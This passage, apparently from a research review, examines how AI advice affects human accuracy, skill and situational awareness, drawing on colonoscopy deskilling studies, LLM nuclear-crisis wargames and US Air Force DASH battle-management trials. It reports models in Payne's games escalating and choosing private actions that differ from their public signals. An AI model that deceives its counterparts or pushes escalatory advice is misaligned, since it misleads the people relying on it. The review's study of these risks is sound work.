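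*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how thirteen endoscopists in Norway performed once AI was withdrawn. They did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it. For the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, but their adjusted rates before and after AI hardly differed.

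This is reassuring, but the confidence interval for the experienced group still allows a fall of about five points. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group, which by the formula above gives only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 per cent within one group. The beginners' last phase also came about a year and a half after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden any harm from the AI.

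The two studies don't contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so a bad habit could have formed in Poland and faded in Norway. People may also learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study compared only six endoscopists.

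A stronger withdrawal test of a language-model adviser would randomise people rather than dates. Half of a group of analysts, chosen at random, would use the adviser for six months, and the rest would work without it. All of them would work on new cases without the adviser before the six months, immediately afterwards and again a month later. Suppose accuracy falls from 80 to 74 per cent among the users and from 80 to 79 per cent among the others. The adviser then accounts for 5 points of the users' 6-point loss. If the users are back at 79 per cent a month later, they had probably fallen into a habit of relying on the adviser, but if they are still at 74 per cent, they have more likely lost a skill.

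Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. An organisation that did this would get a withdrawal test every few weeks. But these periods might also preserve the skill, so the records would not show what happens to people who never work without the AI.

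## Why existing research leaves these effects largely unmeasured

Most of these study designs are decades old, but researchers have rarely used them to study how language-model advice affects people's awareness of a situation. They have measured its effects on accuracy and reliance in physicians, soldiers and thousands of online volunteers, but evidence on deliberation is thin. Some of the common explanations for these gaps are better than others.

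### Models that play against models

Much of the research on AI in military crises involves no human decision makers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The software occasionally replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one, and only that model knew the change was an accident.

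No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but 75 per cent when there was one, because it escalated much further.

Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opens by saying that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the scenarios. But according to figures later in the article, 95 per cent of the games involved nuclear signalling, meaning threats rather than strikes.

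Payne's games provide evidence about how readily models escalate, but not about how often a president would follow their advice. If an adviser recommends a nuclear strike in 60 of 100 crises, a president who follows 1 per cent of those recommendations orders fewer than one strike on average, while one who follows 20 per cent orders 12. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

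In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models play a country's "strategic advisor". The researchers gave each model the same nine rounds of escalating history and had it choose one action in the tenth round, varying only the language of the prompt. Nobody received the advice, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also tests models without human participants. This work is still necessary, because researchers can't study the effect of escalatory advice without knowing when models give it.

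*ChatBench* (2025), an exception from outside the military, compares users alone, models alone and users with models on 396 exam questions, using 7,336 conversations. The models' accuracy when tested alone did not predict how accurate people were when using them. This is a strong reason to doubt that model-only wargames can predict what leaders would do.

### The Nellis trial and the missing pair

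Other studies include both people and models but test them separately. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and played a wargame about a crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions, and GPT-4o on 9. The experts never saw the models' choices, so the study can't show whether seeing them would have changed the experts' decisions.

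A US Air Force trial in Las Vegas in September 2025 has attracted more attention. Its official name is DASH 3, but people often call it the Nellis trial, after the nearby air base. Software tools and military operators from the United States, Canada and Britain produced plans for problems such as an airstrike or the protection of a drifting ship.

Press accounts disagree about the results. The Lithuanian news site Diena.lt reports that AI was 97 per cent faster and that 90 per cent of its proposals were acceptable. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reverses these figures. The tools were "up to 90% faster", and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The speed figure is rather imprecise, since the article also gives the tools' time as under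 a minute, a saving of about 95 per cent.

The comparison of 97 with 48 per cent is between the best tool and people in general. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the company behind that tool had also cleaned up the data and reworked the written material beforehand. The operators faced severe time pressure and problems outside their normal training.

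Even a fair comparison would not measure how well officers plan with the tool. Operators did work with the tools, and one lieutenant described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. According to the War on the Rocks commentary, experienced operators caught hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some plans unworkable. But the Air Force's account doesn't report how often they caught such problems or how good the finished plans were. An officer using the tool might do better than either the tool or an unaided officer by completing an unfinished plan well, but not by accepting a plan that ignores fuel.

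The Air Force had already compared people with and without such tools in July 2025, in a trial called DASH 2. Crews matched weapons to targets, first without the software and then with it. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that researchers collected data on the crews' performance, workload and teamwork. However, the published numbers are mostly about the software, which produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people.

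DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) adds that the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. Some recommendations were still poor. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a Space Force general gives the example of an infrared-guided weapon recommended in cloudy weather. It would be useful to know whether the reasons helped battle managers notice such errors or made them less likely to check the recommendations.

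The trials continued in 2026. After one in May, a captain said that a week earlier his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete a single task, and that with the tool they completed five or six (DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026)). Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. In July, researchers compared runs with and without the tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* quotes the laboratory's lead researcher as saying that good human-machine teaming can "free up an operator's cognitive resources", but it gives no scores showing whether the operators used those resources to keep track of the battle.

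Some of these effects may therefore have been measured but not published. If nobody has measured awareness in these trials, it would be fairly easy to start, because the Air Force already has trained crews, human-performance researchers, and invented scenarios whose true state the organisers know. It could pause each run for two minutes and ask the crew what is happening. It should also report which tools use language models, since its accounts don't make clear how many do.

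### Simulated decision makers

Studying human participants is slow and expensive, so some researchers replace them with language models prompted to behave like people. Cheng and colleagues did this to measure the effects of wording on a large scale, though they stressed that they were not trying to reproduce human decisions. They also had human participants, who deferred to the AI as an expert source in 58.9 per cent of the explanations that were coded. A researcher can prompt a simulated doctor to defer in this way, but that doesn't show how many real doctors would.

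The case for using language models to simulate human participants is that their answers often resemble people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) accepts this but presents evidence that models don't react as people do when a small change of wording alters the meaning. This is a serious weakness when simulating how people respond to differently worded advice.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites evidence that models also exaggerate the majority's response and understate how much people differ. Suppose 30 of 100 officers would believe a false report that a bridge is open. If nearly all the simulated officers respond as the majority would, perhaps only two or three will believe it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the advice is safe.

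Lamparth and colleagues found that it made no significant difference whether they described simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. They also found a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions, which would therefore be of little use for studying whether an adviser narrows a staff's debate. Newer models may play such roles better.

Simulation is probably least suited to studying awareness. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), 30 per cent of people rated one long hospital discharge summary as somewhat or extremely difficult, but none of the simulated patients' responses gave it either rating. A model can draw on everything in its input, while a coordinator may skim a file, forget much of it or never open it. Simulated coordinators could help researchers find badly worded questions before an experiment, but they can't show how many real coordinators would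 look at the telephone log.

### Why accuracy is easier to measure

Much of the evidence on automation comes from aids that give a label, a score or an alarm. Only two of the nine primary studies behind Sánchez's main findings tested a language model, though he chose the studies himself, so the proportion may differ across the whole field. The clinical trials and Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments did test language models, but they too mainly scored people's answers.

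Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured accuracy and 13 measured over-reliance. None of the objective measures they list tests participants' knowledge of the situation. This is unsurprising in a review of research on reliance, but the NASA and CAE trials, which put people in a changing situation, didn't test their knowledge of it either.

Studies probably leave awareness unmeasured more because tests of it take a lot of work to prepare than because they require a simulation with a known ground truth. The need for a simulation is a common explanation, but it is only partly right, because researchers can also test awareness with written cases. Cheng and colleagues took 363 questions, with answers, from the US medical licensing exam's official website, whereas a researcher who wants to test awareness has to invent a case, scatter its facts through a folder of documents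 and write questions about each fact.

Exam questions also leave little for people to miss, because they put the relevant facts into a paragraph or two. A doctor who reads the question has seen nearly everything, including details that might have taken an hour to find in a real patient's records. More trials of this kind would improve our knowledge of diagnostic accuracy but reveal little about situational awareness.

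### Busy experts and secret data

Senior decision makers are few and busy, but researchers can recruit experienced people. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 experts from the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities. Military analysts volunteered for Dantas's (2026) study, *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, which had funding from the Brazilian Air Force. So an experiment on individuals, like the one with 90 emergency coordinators, is feasible.

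Studying whole staffs is much harder. Even the 48 teams that Lamparth and colleagues studied would have been too few to detect an adviser's effect unless it was very large. Researchers will never have a large sample of presidents, so studies of the officials who brief them are the best available substitute.

Secrecy doesn't have to prevent experiments. At Nellis, the Air Force used unclassified imitations of command networks and their data, because the real ones are classified and getting new software approved for them can take months. This allowed six companies and two allied countries to take part. But the operators had to work with unfamiliar data, which probably lowered their unaided scores and made the tools look better.

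Secrecy is a much greater problem for studies of real operations. Outside researchers can't examine the chat logs or find out what commanders knew when they approved a strike. That is why the public account of the Chinese ship depends on anonymous sources.

### Models change faster than people

The model used in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial is published. Sánchez's 2026 review still bases its conclusion about open-ended diagnosis on a trial with GPT-4. Lamparth and colleagues' results varied a good deal among three OpenAI models. However, Payne found that his models' playing styles resembled those of earlier models in simpler games, so some findings may hold for later models.

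How people respond to advice probably changes more slowly than the advice itself. If a hospital replaces its model, testers can quickly measure the new one's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They can then combine it with what an earlier trial found about doctors. For example, if CORA's accuracy rose from 87.5 to 95 per cent, and physicians were still right on 89.6 per cent of the questions it got right and 33.7 per cent of those it got wrong, their overall accuracy would be:

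0.95 × 89.6 + 0.05 × 33.7 = 86.8 per cent

This would improve on the 82.6 per cent they achieved. The estimate could be wrong, because physicians who see fewer errors may check less carefully, and the new model's errors may be harder to spot. A small follow-up trial could test this and would be much easier than starting again.

### Who takes part in developers' tests

Developers could test each new model with users before releasing it, but they have rarely done so. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) cites a finding that fewer than 6 per cent of generative-AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of human interaction with the system. The share may well be higher now.

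When people take part in evaluations, they usually rate the model's output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that these raters act as measuring instruments, so the evaluation doesn't show how the model changes what people can do. A rater might correctly mark a summary as accurate, but that rating doesn't show whether an officer who relied on the summary would know what it left out.

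The paper focuses on misuse, particularly how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. To measure that, researchers have to compare people with and without the model. Developers who already do this for would-be attackers could use the same method to test whether the model makes honest users less accurate or less aware of their situation.

The DASH trials are a partial exception to the lack of users in developers' tests. Software developers often sat beside the battle managers and changed the tools in response to what they heard. This probably made the tools easier to use, but the battle managers couldn't tell developers about missing information unless they noticed it was missing.

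### What older research already predicts

Human factors researchers described automation bias and loss of awareness long before chatbots existed. Their decades of research on pilots, controllers and other operators help predict what language-model advice will do, and nobody needs another experiment to establish that people sometimes follow a machine's mistakes. But the older findings don't all carry over equally well to advice in prose.

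| Prediction from research on earlier automation | How well it carries over to advice in prose |
|---|---|
| **People follow some wrong advice.** | Well supported. Wrong advice misled physicians and chatbot users, though its effect varied widely. |
| **People check less when an aid is nearly always right.** | Plausible but largely untested, because most experiments include far more errors than a good adviser would make. |
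| **People miss what an aid does not flag.** | Likely to apply to facts that a summary omits, but researchers have hardly tested this. |
| **People who supervise automation lose track of the situation.** | Uncertain. A person reading a summary may be paying close attention but has not seen the evidence. |
| **People can learn an aid's error rate and adjust to it.** | Doubtful, because a language-model adviser's error rate changes with the question. |

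Research on alarms is also a poor guide to what happens when an adviser answers follow-up questions, agrees with the user or suggests a set of options. Batista and Griffiths tested one such effect with a chatbot that chose examples that fitted people's mistaken guesses. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), which applies the older concepts to military command, argues that people working with AI reach shared awareness in a "fundamentally different" way from human teams. Although this is not an experimental result, it is a reason not to assume that the old findings apply unchanged to work with AI.

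The older research can support opposite predictions about situational awareness. A tool that takes over routine work may leave an officer more attention for the battle, as the Air Force's researchers hope, or it may leave her so little to do that she stops following the battle. Which effect is larger probably depends on the tool and the task.

Theory also doesn't predict the size of the effects, which an organisation needs to know before it adopts an adviser. The theory of automation bias predicts that wrong advice will lower officers' accuracy, but not whether the loss will be 4 points or 40. If right advice adds 16 points and wrong advice costs 4, the adviser raises average accuracy as long as less than 80 per cent of its advice is wrong. If the loss is 40 points, that threshold falls to about 29 per cent.
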